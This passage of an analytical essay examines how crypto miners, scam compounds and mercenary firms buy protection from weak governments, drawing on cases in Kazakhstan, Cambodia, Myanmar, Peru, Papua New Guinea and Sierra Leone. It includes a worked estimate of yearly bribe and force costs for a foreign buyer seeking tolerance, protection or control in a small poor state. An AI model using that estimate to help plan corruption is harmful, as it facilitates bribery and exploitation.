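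Some of the owners were well connected. CoinDesk's *Kazakhstan Crackdown Forces 106 More Crypto Mines to Close* (2022) reports that officials named Bolat Nazarbayev, a brother of the former president, and Alexander Klebanov, who chaired a large electricity company. OCCRP's *Kazakhstan Arrests 23 for Running Crypto Crime Ring* adds a former chairman of the state gas company and a former head of the national police's drug crime department. Such owners might have expected inspectors to stay away, although the reports don't show that anyone paid for that.

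The timing was political. Two days before officials named Bolat Nazarbayev, they arrested his nephew, and bne IntelliNews describes both events as part of Tokayev's effort to weaken the former president's family. The government called the closure of Nazarbayev's mines voluntary and didn't directly accuse him of mining illegally. The power shortage explains why Tokayev went after mining, but the purge better explains which names his officials published.

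Kazakhstan still allows mining, but energy caps and tighter regulation have made the country much less attractive to miners. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) put its share of the world total at 2.1 per cent in January.

### The same course in other countries

Other governments also offered cheap power and either welcomed miners or ignored them, then changed their minds when the grid came under strain and the public got angry.

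Iran began licensing crypto mines in 2019. Licensed mines paid much more for electricity than subsidised customers, which gave miners a good reason not to register. During blackouts in May 2021, President Hassan Rouhani banned all mining for almost four months and said that about 85 per cent of it was unlicensed.

Critics have long accused the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, of running or sheltering unlicensed crypto mines, some on premises that power inspectors can't enter. The Guards own large businesses and have a use for money that sanctions can't easily block, but the accusation relies heavily on unnamed officials and opposition media. During a power shortage in January 2021, the authorities switched off one of the country's largest mines, a Chinese-Iranian site at Rafsanjan, even though it had a licence and reported military links.

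Ethiopia had new hydroelectric dams and badly needed the dollars that foreign miners could pay. By 2025 its state power company had stopped accepting new miners because it had no spare capacity to sell them. The miners already there have stayed, and Ethiopia had 2.4 per cent of the world's mining in the third quarter of 2026. Hashrate Index warns that civil conflict makes large investments there risky.

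Paraguay has gone furthest towards a stable arrangement with miners. It shares the Itaipú dam with Brazil and has had more power than it could use. In 2024, after complaints that illegal mines were overloading local lines, senators proposed a temporary ban on mining. The government instead raised miners' tariffs, and Congress increased the penalties for stealing electricity. Paraguay is now the fourth-largest mining country, with 4.7 per cent of global mining. It is politically easier to sell foreign miners power that would otherwise be exported cheaply than power that citizens are short of.

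### How electricity use gives a mine away

A miner can hide from neighbours and tax inspectors more easily than from the power company. One Antminer S19, a common machine at the time of China's ban, draws about 3.25 kilowatts, or roughly 2,300 kilowatt-hours a month. A thousand of them need more than three megawatts, and few other customers use as much power at three in the morning as at noon. The company can also detect stolen electricity by comparing what it sends down a line with what it bills the customers on that line. Once inspectors know which street to search, they can check for heat and fan noise.

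Kuwait used this method in 2025. Its electricity ministry found that about 100 homes in Al-Wafrah were being used to mine crypto, and that some used up to 20 times as much power as a normal house. After the raids, electricity use in the district fell by 55 per cent.

A mine is harder to spot if it has its own generator or sits beside a factory that runs all night. But the miners who stayed in China show that a mine can sometimes keep running after it is spotted. In January 2022 they did a fifth of the world's bitcoin mining, which would have needed something like two gigawatts, about ten times what Kazakh officials cut off that February. Some Chinese power companies and local governments almost certainly knew about a good part of it and let it continue.

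### Land and guards for the scammers

Scam compounds earn far more than most mines and do much more harm. UNICRI's *Crime Justice Trends Quarterly* (2026) cites UN estimates that cyber-scam operations take about $64 billion a year worldwide, more than $43.8 billion of it in the Mekong region of Southeast Asia. These figures are rough, since American prosecutors quote an estimate of $50 billion to $75 billion for Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar alone. CSIS's *Cyber Scamming Goes Global* reports that most centres belong to a Chinese-speaking "landlord". The landlord, who also needs protectors, looks after the site while other groups run scams from it.

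On Myanmar's border with Thailand, militias protected the scam compounds. In 2017 a company led by She Zhijiang, a Chinese-born businessman, agreed with a Karen militia called the Border Guard Force to build a new town at Shwe Kokko. Other compounds, including KK Park, grew up along the river that marks the border. The militia was nominally part of Myanmar's army, which largely left it alone. In 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned the militia, by then renamed the Karen National Army, and accused it of leasing land to criminal groups, selling them electricity and guarding their compounds.

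A militia can supply land and armed men, and so provide practical security that weak governments usually can't. But it can't issue passports, and it has no standing to refuse another country's extradition request. The Karen militias also depended on Thailand for much of the compounds' electricity and internet.

In Cambodia, the people who protected scam operators had the backing of a recognised state. The operators worked with politically connected businessmen who owned casinos, hotels and land. In 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned one of these businessmen, Senator Ly Yong Phat, over a resort where it said traffickers had forced people to work on scams.

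### Prince Group's "risk control"

The best-documented case is that of Chen Zhi, the Chinese-born founder of Prince Group, one of Cambodia's largest conglomerates. According to DW, Chen had advised both Prime Minister Hun Manet and his father and predecessor, Hun Sen. In October 2025, American prosecutors charged Chen with conspiring to commit fraud and launder money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint In Rem* (2025) alleges that Prince Group built and ran at least ten forced-labour compounds, and that two buildings held 1,250 phones that controlled 76,000 social media accounts.

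Prosecutors also say that Chen kept ledgers of bribes. One tracked hundreds of millions of dollars repaid to associates for bribes and luxury purchases, including a yacht worth more than $3 million for a senior foreign government official. Another official received watches worth millions and in 2020 helped Chen get a diplomatic passport, which Chen used to travel to the United States in 2023.

One Prince Group executive was in charge of "risk control", which meant monitoring investigations and bargaining with police. Officials sold the company advance warning of raids, and he boasted that crackdowns on compounds never touched it. In 2023 he allegedly told a Chinese law enforcement official to have local police extort other businesses and then offer them protection in the company's name. "Rob them first and then protect them," he said. This fits Tilly's definition of a racket, except that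 a private company was apparently hiring the police to create the threat. ifeng's *太子集团又一“幕后大佬”找到了？* (2026) summarises a press investigation that tentatively identified the executive, who has not been charged.

Chen allegedly did much of his bargaining with China's police and intelligence services. He seems to have understood that his hosts might not be able to resist Beijing, so he tried to buy protection from Chinese officials as well.

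The same executive claimed that Prince Group had earned over $30 million a day in 2018 from scams and related business. That would be about $11 billion a year, close to the complaint's lowest estimate of $12.5 billion for Cambodia's entire scam industry. He was probably exaggerating or thinking of the best days.

Prince Group allegedly used some of the stolen money to mine bitcoin in Laos and Texas, and through an operation called Lubian, which had sites in China and Iran and was for a time the sixth largest in the world. Newly mined bitcoins aren't linked to earlier crimes, so mining was a way to launder money, and Chen boasted that the profit was considerable "because there is no cost". A miner spending stolen money can afford to pay more for electricity than honest competitors can.

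Chen's wealth was much less secure than his compounds because Cambodian officials couldn't protect money held outside the country. When the charges became public, the United States already held 127,271 bitcoins from his private wallets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds* valued them at about $15 billion and described the forfeiture action as the largest in the department's history.

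Chen stayed free for almost three more months. In January 2026 Cambodia arrested him and sent him to China at China's request, according to *Founder and Chairman of Prince Group Arrested* (2026) by AKP, the Cambodian state news agency. Cambodia had also revoked his citizenship (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026). Chinese authorities formally arrested him on 6 July. Caixin's *押解回国半年后 跨境赌诈犯罪集团头目陈志被批捕* (2026) lists fraud, running casinos and intentional injury among the suspected offences, but not bribery, though the list may be incomplete. Court-appointed liquidators in the British Virgin Islands are now pursuing 30 offshore companies linked to him, and Chinese victims may eventually be able to claim some of the money, according to Caixin's *独家｜太子集团联合临时清算人：中国受害者或可申报债权* (2026).

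The American charges remain allegations, and an American jury may never hear them because Chen is in Chinese custody. Hun Manet told AFP that his government "did not know that he was the kingpin". But according to the complaint, police found two missing people at one of the compounds, and an associate then advised Chen to use his police connections. If that is accurate, at least some Cambodian police knew what was happening there.

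### KK Park loses its power and its internet

Foreign governments first tried to cut off supplies to the compounds on the Myanmar border. In January 2025 traffickers lured a Chinese actor, Wang Xing, to a compound there, and the outcry in China pressured Thailand to act. The next month Thailand cut off electricity, fuel and internet to several places across the border. The militias handed over thousands of workers, but the larger compounds ran generators and connected through Starlink, the satellite internet service from the American company SpaceX. Ahmad (2025) reported in *Thailand's Efforts to Dismantle Scam Compounds Near Myanmar Border Fall Short* that a Thai opposition lawmaker had complained the campaign was failing.

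Myanmar's army raided the KK Park compound in October 2025. That week SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink terminals near suspected scam centres in the country. A militia guarding a compound can keep police out, but it can't stop a foreign company from disabling terminals remotely.

The Thai news site Prachatai (2026) reports that demolition crews then moved into KK Park and Shwe Kokko, but the scammers didn't disappear. In June 2026, a human rights group counted more than 5,300 people still trapped in centres near the Thai border, according to Memphis Sun's *Over 5,000 people trapped in scam centers near Thailand-Myanmar border*.

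Many operators moved to another part of the border. Two Burma News International articles describe these moves. *Telecom Scam Operations Relocate to Three Pagoda Pass Amid Crackdown Pressure* reports that gangs moved south to Three Pagodas Pass in July, after Myanmar's rulers had warned the leaders of a second Karen militia, the DKBA. *Cyber Scam Operations Relocate to DKBA-Controlled Territory Amid Escalating Border Clashes* reports that others went deeper into DKBA territory in September to get away from fighting. Militias that still held land could rent out more of it even after soldiers destroyed buildings.

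China's role in the scam industry is disputed. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Exploitation of Scam Centers in Southeast Asia* (2025) argues that the syndicates won at least implicit backing from Beijing by promoting its infrastructure projects and propaganda abroad. The commission advises the US Congress on threats from China, so it was likely to look for such ties. Any such backing did not protect the families who ran scam centres in Kokang, in northern Myanmar. China executed 11 members of one family in January 2026.

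### From compounds to hotel rooms

Cambodia began a year-long crackdown on scam compounds in July 2025. Officials reportedly raided or intervened at 190 suspected sites in early 2026, according to Humanity Research Consultancy's *The Scam Compounds Brief* (2026). In August, the government announced that no compounds remained.

Amnesty International identified 86 scam compounds in April, up from 53 a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026). That count makes the government's August announcement hard to believe, though it doesn't prove that the industry grew, because operations were also splitting into smaller ones, some of them in residential areas. In *Cambodia’s Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry’s Global Spread* (Le, 2026), Mark Taylor, a consultant who used to work for the American aid agency in Cambodia,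 says that police closed buildings and arrested forced labourers but left most of the bosses alone.

Many of those bosses, most of them Chinese or Taiwanese, moved to hotels, restaurants and apartments in Cambodia or abroad. Le traces them to countries including Vietnam, Timor-Leste, Pakistan, Georgia and Nigeria. Police in Sri Lanka arrested more than 1,000 foreigners over alleged cybercrime in the first months of 2026. Researchers thought syndicates had chosen the country for its relaxed visa rules, good telecommunications and weak enforcement of cybercrime law. Humanity Research Consultancy's *The Scam Compounds Brief Special Issue* (2026), which follows Chinese-speaking syndicates around the world from 2010, shows that the move abroad is not entirely new.

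The new sites are much cheaper to set up. Scammers can now buy scripts, stolen data and money laundering services on Telegram, and they can use second-hand phones. Ngo Minh Hieu, a Vietnamese investigator, estimates that a 15-person operation in Vietnam would cost less than $4,000 to start. One larger group rented a hotel in Thanh Hoa province in June 2026 and brought its equipment from Cambodia. It hired no Vietnamese staff and avoided Vietnamese victims to keep from attracting the local police's attention. Police still charged 88 foreigners in October.

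### Tolerance for miners, protection for compounds

Most miners paid only for tolerance. Mining was legal in many of the places they went, so they needed officials to keep the power on and perhaps to ignore a missing licence. A scam compound holding hundreds of captives needed police who would warn it of raids and return escapees, or a militia that would shoot at intruders.

Compounds could also pay far more than mines. Estimates in the American complaint put their revenue at $50 billion to $75 billion a year from about 350,000 workers, or roughly $140,000 to $210,000 per worker. A compound with 1,000 workers would therefore take in at least $140 million a year. A 100-megawatt mine paying the median price would spend about $39 million a year on electricity alone, and that money goes to a power company, which has no particular reason to pay the police.

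The scam compounds had stronger protection than the miners, and it probably lasted longer. Chen's compounds operated for about a decade, while Kazakhstan went from welcoming miners to raiding them in about a year. But while miners mostly annoyed their hosts, the compounds were involved in crimes against citizens of China and the United States, whose governments eventually reached the people and money behind them.

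Under pressure, scammers have started to behave more like the miners who stayed in China, working from small sites and hoping to avoid notice. This suits scammers better than miners, because fifteen people with second-hand phones use no more electricity than an ordinary office, while a miner who spreads 100 megawatts of machines across fifty buildings still needs 100 megawatts.

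## How much does protection from a weak government cost?

Buyers and sellers of protection rarely record prices. American prosecutors say that Chen Zhi of Prince Group kept ledgers of bribes, but the best records come from Peru. The secret-police chief there, Vladimiro Montesinos, made the people he bribed sign receipts and filmed many of them taking the cash.

### Montesinos's price list

In the 1990s Montesinos ran much of Peru's government in the name of its president, Alberto Fujimori, who wanted a third term in 2000. McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, used the receipts, contracts and videotapes to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000:

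| | Usual bribe per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress | $5,000–20,000 | under $300,000 |
| Senior judges | $5,000–10,000 | about $250,000 (all judges) |
| Main television channels | $500,000–1.5 million | over $3 million |

The figure for Congress is the most reliable. Receipts cover only about $100,000 of the judges' total, and McMillan and Zoido guessed the rest from what similar judges received. The television total depends on how much Channel 5 received. McMillan and Zoido describe its bribe as similar to Channel 2's $500,000 a month, but they also list a $9 million contract for it, the same amount Channel 4 received for six months. The total for the three main channels exceeds $3 million a month only if the larger figure for Channel 5 is correct.

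On these figures, Montesinos spent roughly $43 million a year, or about $1.50 per Peruvian. Much of it was public money from his agency's secret budget and other ministries.

McMillan and Zoido use revealed preference, inferring what people value from what they are willing to pay. A television channel owner typically received about a hundred times as much as a politician, so they conclude that television was the strongest check on the government.

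Their own account of the bargaining weakens that conclusion. Fujimori's party had won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, so Montesinos needed only ten of the 69 opposition members and could ignore anyone who asked too much. He also needed only three of the five Supreme Court judges. But he needed every widely watched television channel, because a single one could broadcast a scandal to the whole country, so each owner could hold out for more. A judge may have been cheap because Montesinos could bribe another instead, and the price shows only that he valued the judge's help at that much or more. His statement that he met the channel owners every day to plan the evening news is better evidence of television's importance.

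Each person's price depended on haggling. One congressman refused $5,000 a month because he would spend it in a week, and got $20,000. Another member held out for three weeks, with advice from her husband, a mayor, and got $50,000. Montesinos usually paid monthly, which gave people more reason to stay loyal than a lump sum would have.

An outsider in a fragile state could not count on these prices. Peru had a working state, and its members of Congress already received about $9,000 a month in salary and expenses. Officials in a poorer country might accept less. But Montesinos could also apply pressure that an ordinary buyer could not. He tapped telephones, filmed people in a brothel and could steer cases to friendly judges. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, said he had turned down a $19 million bribe six months before the government took away his citizenship. A judge then gave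 control of the channel to other shareholders. Later owners knew what could happen if they refused a bribe, which presumably lowered the price they would accept.

### How officials set their prices

Officials who each charge separately can make a route more expensive than a single corrupt boss would. Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Corruption*, set out this idea, and a simple example shows how it works. Suppose that 100 trucks a day would use a road if it were free, and that one fewer travels for every dollar of bribes on the journey. A boss who controls all the checkpoints would charge $50 in total. If the officers act independently, each ignores the traffic that his own charge takes away from the others:

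| Independent officers | Total bribe per truck | Trucks per day | Officers' combined income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | 50 | $2,500 |
| 2 | $67 | 33 | $2,222 |
| 5 | $83 | 17 | $1,389 |
| 10 | $91 | 9 | $826 |

With ten officers, truckers pay nearly twice as much as they would pay one boss, and the officers together earn a third of what the boss would. This result depends on each truck having to pass every checkpoint. If the officers were on ten parallel roads instead, they would compete for trucks and bribes would fall. Montesinos's congressmen were in a similar position because he could replace one with another, but he needed every television channel, so each could demand more.

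Olken and Barron (2009), in *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, tested the theory in Indonesia. They sent observers on 304 truck journeys to and from the province of Aceh. The observers did not stand out, because drivers usually travelled with an assistant. They recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments, averaging about $40 a trip, or 13 per cent of the trip's cost. Officers rarely gave a pretext, mentioning a specific violation in only 21 of 5,387 checkpoint payments.

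A peace agreement had just ended a long civil war in Aceh, and more than 31,000 soldiers and police were leaving. On one of the two routes, the number of checkpoints inside the province fell from about 31 to between two and three. The neighbouring province kept its dozen or so checkpoints, and the average bribe there rose by roughly 5 to 8 per cent for every 10 per cent fall in the number of checkpoints on the route. A single boss setting the bribes would have raised the average by about 10 per cent to keep the total the same. The result is consistent with officers setting their bribes separately, although some estimates are too imprecise to rule out a single boss.

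Checkpoints near the end of a journey charged more than those near the start, because a driver who has almost arrived has fewer bribes left to pay and more to lose by being stopped. An investor with a nearly finished mine is in a similar position. Officers also charged more for newer trucks and valuable cargo.

Firms face the same kind of pricing. *Who Must Pay Bribes and How Much?* (Svensson 2003) found that much of the variation in what Ugandan firms paid was explained by their ability to pay and their "refusal power", meaning how easily they could do without the official. *Eight Questions about Corruption* (Svensson 2005) reports that more than 80 per cent of the firms said they needed to pay bribes, and that bribes made up about 8 per cent of total costs for those that paid. The firms that avoided paying had kept their dealings with the state to a minimum. Household bribes may work similarly.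 *Is Bribery Really Regressive?*, which covers Peru and Uganda, presents a model in which officials seek bribes more often from rich clients, and an official without competitors can charge them more.

A very rich buyer should expect to pay more than the local rate, especially if it needs a particular government's signature. Hiding its wealth would help lower the price, but would also make it harder to convince officials that it could keep paying for years.

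### Why bribes can be so small

The economist Gordon Tullock noticed that bribes and political donations are often tiny compared with the favours they seem to buy. Marginal Revolution's *The Tullock paradox* (2006) quotes an estimate that $192,000 in contributions from American sugar producers in 1985 decided a vote worth more than $5 billion in subsidies over five years. That is about $26,000 of subsidy for each dollar contributed. *Trivial Bribes and the Corruption Ban* (Rasmusen and Ramseyer, 1994) describes a New York congressman who helped save a huge dockyard from bankruptcy and received three Florida holidays worth $3,000.

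They explain such prices by legislators' failure to coordinate. Suppose that voters will punish the whole legislature if it passes an unpopular law. A member who expects the law to pass will be punished however he votes, so even a trivial bribe is worth taking. If all the members reason this way, the law passes for almost nothing and they all end up worse off. In another possible outcome of the model, members expect the law to fail and refuse small bribes, so a buyer can't rely on getting a low price.

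*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider can sway a committee at no cost if it can reward decisive votes differently from others. The outsider could promise each member a large sum for a yes vote that decides the matter, and a token amount for any other yes vote. Everyone then has a reason to vote yes, so no single vote is decisive and the outsider never has to pay the large sum.

Louis-Sidois and Musolff, in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, calculate that to be sure of winning a simultaneous vote, a buyer must bribe at least 50 per cent more members than it needs. Montesinos, who needed ten, paid twelve to change parties and five more to stay in their parties and inform for him. Twelve is fewer than the fifteen the model would require, but he also had their signed promises, which could ruin them.

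Another answer to Tullock is that the favours are worth less than they seem. The political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere argues in Cato Unbound's *Empirical Assumptions about Rents* (2013) that the gains from influencing government are not out of line with the returns on other investments. This is plausible for ordinary lobbying, where a company may spend money for years and get nothing, but it is harder to apply to the sugar vote.

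Rasmusen and Ramseyer expect dictators to charge more than legislators, since a dictator doesn't have to coordinate with anyone. Simandou doesn't fit that prediction well. BSGR is known to have paid Mamadie Touré at least $9.42 million, about 0.2 per cent of the value of BSGR's Guinean business, which Vale's purchase put at $4.9 billion. This may be partly because Touré could influence the president but didn't hold his power. The rights were also much less secure than the valuation implied. Rasmusen and Ramseyer mention an older argument that people pay less for a law that politicians may later repeal, and by the same logic a permit that the next president can cancel should sell for less.

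### What different buyers have paid

The form of payment affects how each side behaves afterwards, so these sums are not directly comparable:

| Form of payment | Case | Recorded price |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | Peru, 2000, for most of the bribed members of Congress | $5,000–20,000 a month each |
| Share of the traffic | Guinea-Bissau, 2013, asked by men negotiating for the military | 13 per cent of a cocaine shipment |
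| Campaign money | Peru, 2000, for single payments to politicians | up to $100,000 each |
| Arms and soldiers | Ndebele kingdom, 1888, promised for mineral rights | 1,000 rifles and 100,000 cartridges, besides cash |
| Arms and soldiers | Central African Republic, mid-2020s, asked by Moscow for its own force | $4–15 million a month |
| Equity | Peru, 1999, for 27 per cent of Channel 2 | $3.07 million |
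| Cash to a ruler's circle | Congo, over about a decade, for mining deals | more than $100 million |

A buyer who pays for protection with a share of the traffic pays more as the business grows, while a salary stays fixed. At Bissau's wholesale prices in 2025, before the reported theft lowered them, a 13 per cent share of a tonne of cocaine would have been worth between €1.3 million and €2.1 million. Buyers who fund election campaigns usually have to give to more than one candidate.

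The Central African figure is what Moscow wanted the government to pay, so it roughly measures the value of what a buyer gives a ruler by supplying soldiers for free. Security can be cheap on a small scale. Olken and Barron report that joining a convoy escorted by soldiers or police in Aceh cost between $32 and $64 per truck.

In Peru the briber acquired shares in the company he was bribing. Buyers of protection can also give shares to officials, as when Pentler offered shares to Touré in Guinea. An official who owns part of a mine has less to gain by seizing it, but the shares leave a record that investigators can find.

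### Why recorded prices mislead

Most of these figures come from deals that somebody exposed. Those deals may have been unusually large, or the parties may have been careless or quarrelled over money. Deals that satisfied everyone involved mostly remain secret, so outsiders don't know whether they were cheaper.

Some of the prices were only requests. The negotiators in Guinea-Bissau were talking to informants for American drug agents, who had no real cocaine business to protect and little reason to haggle. People also exaggerate. The truck drivers Olken and Barron interviewed reported more than twice as much in bribes as the observers had recorded on similar trips. The drivers may have wanted their bosses to give them more for expenses. Montesinos told associates that each channel took $2 million a month, more than any of the known contracts.

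Bribes are also only part of the cost. McMillan and Zoido describe how Montesinos got a bank to refinance two channels' debts and then solved a tax problem for the banker. State advertising rose by 52 per cent between 1997 and 1999, partly to reward friendly media. A private buyer doesn't have the government's tax powers, so it would have to offer something else.

Getting caught can cost far more than the protection. Och-Ziff's penalty and compensation payments, part of which related to bribery elsewhere in Africa, came to almost four times its profit on the Congo loans.

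### A rough estimate for a small, poor state

Suppose a country has two million people and a government that raises $250 million a year at home. A foreign buyer wants to run a guarded site there and import equipment for it. The estimate is in present-day dollars and is meant to be right only to the nearest power of ten.

Buying tolerance would cost between $240,000 and $1.2 million a year if 20 officials in the police, customs, the power company and a ministry each received $1,000 to $5,000 a month. The $1,000 figure is somewhat below what a police commander in Culiacán allegedly received, and $5,000 is the bottom of the usual range for senior judges in Peru.

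Protection needs more senior people. If ten officers, ministers, judges and prosecutors each receive $10,000 to $50,000 a month, they cost $1.2 million to $6 million a year. The ruler's circle might want another $3 million to $10 million. The $10 million figure matches the yearly average in the Congo case, although Congo is a far larger country. Elections add perhaps $1 million to $2 million a year if the buyer supports several candidates. The total is about $5 million to $18 million a year.

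These sums assume that everybody stays in office and keeps to the deal. Three additions make the estimate more realistic:

- **Upkeep.** Intermediaries, couriers and people who watch the officials might add a third. About a quarter of Montesinos's secret budget went on salaries and other operating costs, which is a third of what remained.
- **Rival claimants.** Between one and three groups may be able to wreck the arrangement independently. Assume that each wants the full price.
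- **Renegotiation.** Assume that power changes hands every five years and that the new rulers demand an extra year's payment, which adds a fifth.

Together these multiply the cost by between 1.6 and 4.8.

A buyer who wants control also has to supply a force that can dominate the army. Moscow's reported price for the Central African Republic, $48 million to $180 million a year, is the best available guide to what that would cost. The buyer would still have to pay the government for protection, because soldiers can't sign permits or answer extradition requests.

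| | Basic payments per year | With the additions |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | $0.24–1.2 million | $0.4–6 million |
| Protection | $5–18 million | $8–86 million |
| Control | $53–198 million | $56–266 million |

In round numbers, tolerance costs $1 million a year, protection tens of millions, and control more than $100 million. The upper estimate for control exceeds the hypothetical government's entire domestic revenue.

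The estimate for protection may be too high. BSGR's known payments to Touré averaged just over $3 million a year and the Congo bribes averaged about $10 million a year, although both totals may be incomplete. The assumption about rival claimants affects the estimate most, because a buyer who finds one group that can restrain the others could pay a third as much as a buyer who has to pay three groups.

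Renegotiation could easily cost more than one extra year's payment every five years. Shaw found that payments in Guinea-Bissau were modest at first and grew as the elite learned how the cocaine trade worked. In Guinea, according to the government, the next president wanted a share of BSGR's sale price that was more than a hundred times what Touré is known to have received.

The estimate also leaves out the value of the site. Under the condition p ≥ (1 − d)S, a ruler with a *d* of 0.8 needs at least $2 million a year to leave $10 million of seizable equipment alone, and the payments for protection would cover that. For $1 billion of equipment, the minimum would be $200 million a year, more than twice the highest estimate for protection. A buyer with that much at stake would do better to make the equipment useless to anyone who seized it.

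## Why do protection bargains collapse?

A buyer can pay a fair price for protection and still lose it, because terms that satisfied the ruler in the first year may not be enough in the fifth. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies.

### Assets that can't leave

Before a mining company invests, nobody knows whether the mine will be profitable, and the company can take its money and engineers to another country, so the government offers generous terms. Once the mine is running, the company can't move it, and the uncertainty that justified those terms has gone. Local engineers have also begun to learn the business. The government then asks for better terms, and the company usually has to accept them.

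In the earlier model, if a mine becomes five times as valuable, the yearly payment needed to keep the ruler from seizing it also rises fivefold.

Chile's copper industry is the standard example. Two American companies, Anaconda and Kennecott, owned the largest mines. Theodore Moran's *Multinational Corporations and the Politics of Dependence* (1974) describes how successive Chilean governments raised taxes, trained specialists and learned how the industry worked. In the late 1960s the state bought majority stakes in the main mines. In July 1971, under President Salvador Allende, Congress voted unanimously to nationalise the rest. Allende's government then deducted $774 million for past "excess profits" from the companies' compensation, so it owed them nothing for the biggest mines.

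Kennecott had prepared for the seizure of its El Teniente mine in Chile. When it sold the Chilean government 51 per cent of the mine, it lent the proceeds back to the project under a US government guarantee and raised more money from foreign customers and banks. It still lost the mine but recovered much of the loan. Chile was not a fragile state, but a weak government could have done the same, since the seizure required a change in the law and very little force.

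Seizures on this scale have come in waves. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin counted 511 acts of expropriation, affecting 1,535 foreign firms in 76 developing countries, between 1960 and 1976. By the late 1980s they had become rare. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) found that governments were more likely to nationalise oil when its price was high and their institutions were weak. This fits the model, in which a high price raises *S*. But governments can also take an investor's profits by imposing new taxes or threatening to revoke a permit, and counts of expropriations miss most of these cases.

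Movable assets are only a partial defence against seizure. Bitcoin miners could in principle ship their computers out of Kazakhstan, but when the power grid came under strain, officials seized many of the machines before the miners moved them.

### The general left out of the deal

In Papua New Guinea, the army ended the government's bargain with a mercenary firm. Rebels on the island of Bougainville had forced the huge Panguna copper mine to close in 1989, and Prime Minister Julius Chan had promised to end the war before the 1997 election. On 31 January 1997, after repeated military failures, his government signed a secret $36 million contract with the British firm Sandline International. WSWS's *Mercenary scandal continues to plague Papua New Guinea government* (1998) reports that Sandline was to supply helicopter gunships, rockets and 70 personnel. Its chief, Tim Spicer, had also proposed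 that the firm receive a stake in the recaptured mine, according to Mail & Guardian's *Executive Outcomes sought payment in mine stakes* (1997).

The finance minister, Chris Haiveta, could waive the tender rules only for transactions of up to 500,000 kina. The contract was worth about 50 million, so he treated it as a hundred separate parcels. The Second Sandline Inquiry's *Initial Report of the Commission of Inquiry into Transparency in Government Dealings* concluded that he had exceeded his powers.

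Brigadier General Jerry Singirok, who commanded the army, had discussed the idea with Spicer in 1996 and told his minister that the offer looked good. Devpolicy's *A matter of conscience?* (2023), a review of Singirok's memoir, describes how he came to believe that he was losing his command because of the contract and that some politicians stood to profit from it. An Australian journalist exposed the deal on 18 February, and four days later Singirok began planning to stop it. His special forces detained Spicer and the other mercenaries. On 17 March he announced on the radio that he had cancelled the operation, and gave Chan and two ministers 48 hours to resign.

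Prime Minister Chan sacked him that night but couldn't revive the contract. Chan defeated a motion in parliament calling on him to resign, then stood aside for an inquiry. He returned to office in June and lost his seat in that year's election.

Singirok says he acted from conscience. The reviewer, Henry Ivarature, is sceptical because Singirok backed the contract until Sandline had received its first $18 million, had reason to fear for his job, and had secretly taken money from another arms supplier. Whatever his motives, the general commanded the soldiers closest to the mercenaries, and the deal gave him little reason to protect them.

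RAND's *Russian Private Military Companies May Become a Security Threat to Their Hosts* (2026) argues that hired forces create friction inside the host's army, so a ruler who hires them to prevent a coup may become more exposed to one. This is plausible, but RAND presents it as a risk and doesn't show that governments that hire such forces suffer more coups than similar governments that don't.

Even a valid contract with a recognised government could protect only Sandline's fee, not its operation in Bougainville. In October 1998 an international tribunal ruled that the contract was valid regardless of Papua New Guinea's own laws, and awarded the company the unpaid $18 million plus costs and interest. The Independent put the total at more than $30 million, while WSWS put it at more than $22 million. Sandline then sent investigators and bailiffs after the government's assets, according to The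 Independent's *Sandline wins pounds 11m court battle over anti-terrorist action*.

### Executive Outcomes in Sierra Leone

Sandline had subcontracted part of the Bougainville job to Executive Outcomes, a South African firm that had just lost a far more successful contract in Sierra Leone. In early 1995, rebels of the Revolutionary United Front (RUF) were close to the capital, Freetown, and had stopped most of the mining that funded the government. Two men from the mining company Branch Energy introduced the country's military ruler, Valentine Strasser, to Executive Outcomes.

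According to Douglas's *Fighting for diamonds*, the firm would supply 150 to 200 soldiers with helicopters for $2 million a month. The government had no cash, so it promised half the tax revenue from a titanium mine, Sierra Rutile, once the mine reopened. The mine didn't reopen, and its taxes would have come to only about $15 million a year, against an annual bill of $24 million. Around the same time, Branch Energy obtained a 25-year lease on a diamond property with reserves valued at $1.2 billion.

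The soldiers did what they had promised. They and the troops they had trained broke the siege of Freetown in ten days and soon retook the main diamond fields. Their attacks in 1996 helped push the RUF into signing a peace agreement.

The government paid nothing between May and November 1995. Ahmad Tejan Kabbah, who won the presidency in March 1996, said the country couldn't afford the contract, and the monthly fee fell to $1.2 million, then $900,000, then $700,000. Executive Outcomes accepted each cut. It was already owed millions and presumably had a better chance of collecting if it stayed, so the debt weakened its bargaining position much as a finished mine weakens an investor's. By its own account, it received $15.7 million of the $35.3 million due. The Sierra Leone Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *External Actors and their Impact on the Conflict* says it received about a third.

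Executive Outcomes left in January 1997, but accounts differ on who forced it out. Pech and Hassan (1997) report in *Sierra Leone's Faustian bargain* that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) refused to fund the company's bill and that foreign opposition to the mercenaries was growing. Crimes of War says the World Bank ordered Kabbah to end the contract. Sources close to the IMF said the Fund pressed the government to cut its deficit without specifying how, an account Douglas finds convincing.

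The rebels had the most direct influence on the firm's departure. They insisted on it in the peace talks, and the agreement of 30 November 1996 gave the firm five weeks to leave. Donors probably made the contract harder to afford and to defend, but there is little evidence that they ordered an end to it.

On 25 May 1997, soldiers overthrew Kabbah. Executive Outcomes had offered him a 500-man force and an intelligence unit to watch for plots, and he hadn't replied. The firm presented the coup as proof of its value. The firm may well have prevented a coup while it was there, but officers had already been plotting in September 1996, before it left. Kabbah was planning to halve the army and favoured a rival militia, which gave soldiers a grievance regardless of who was guarding him. About 900 Nigerian troops had arrived in March, but they failed to save him.

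### When the protector can't protect

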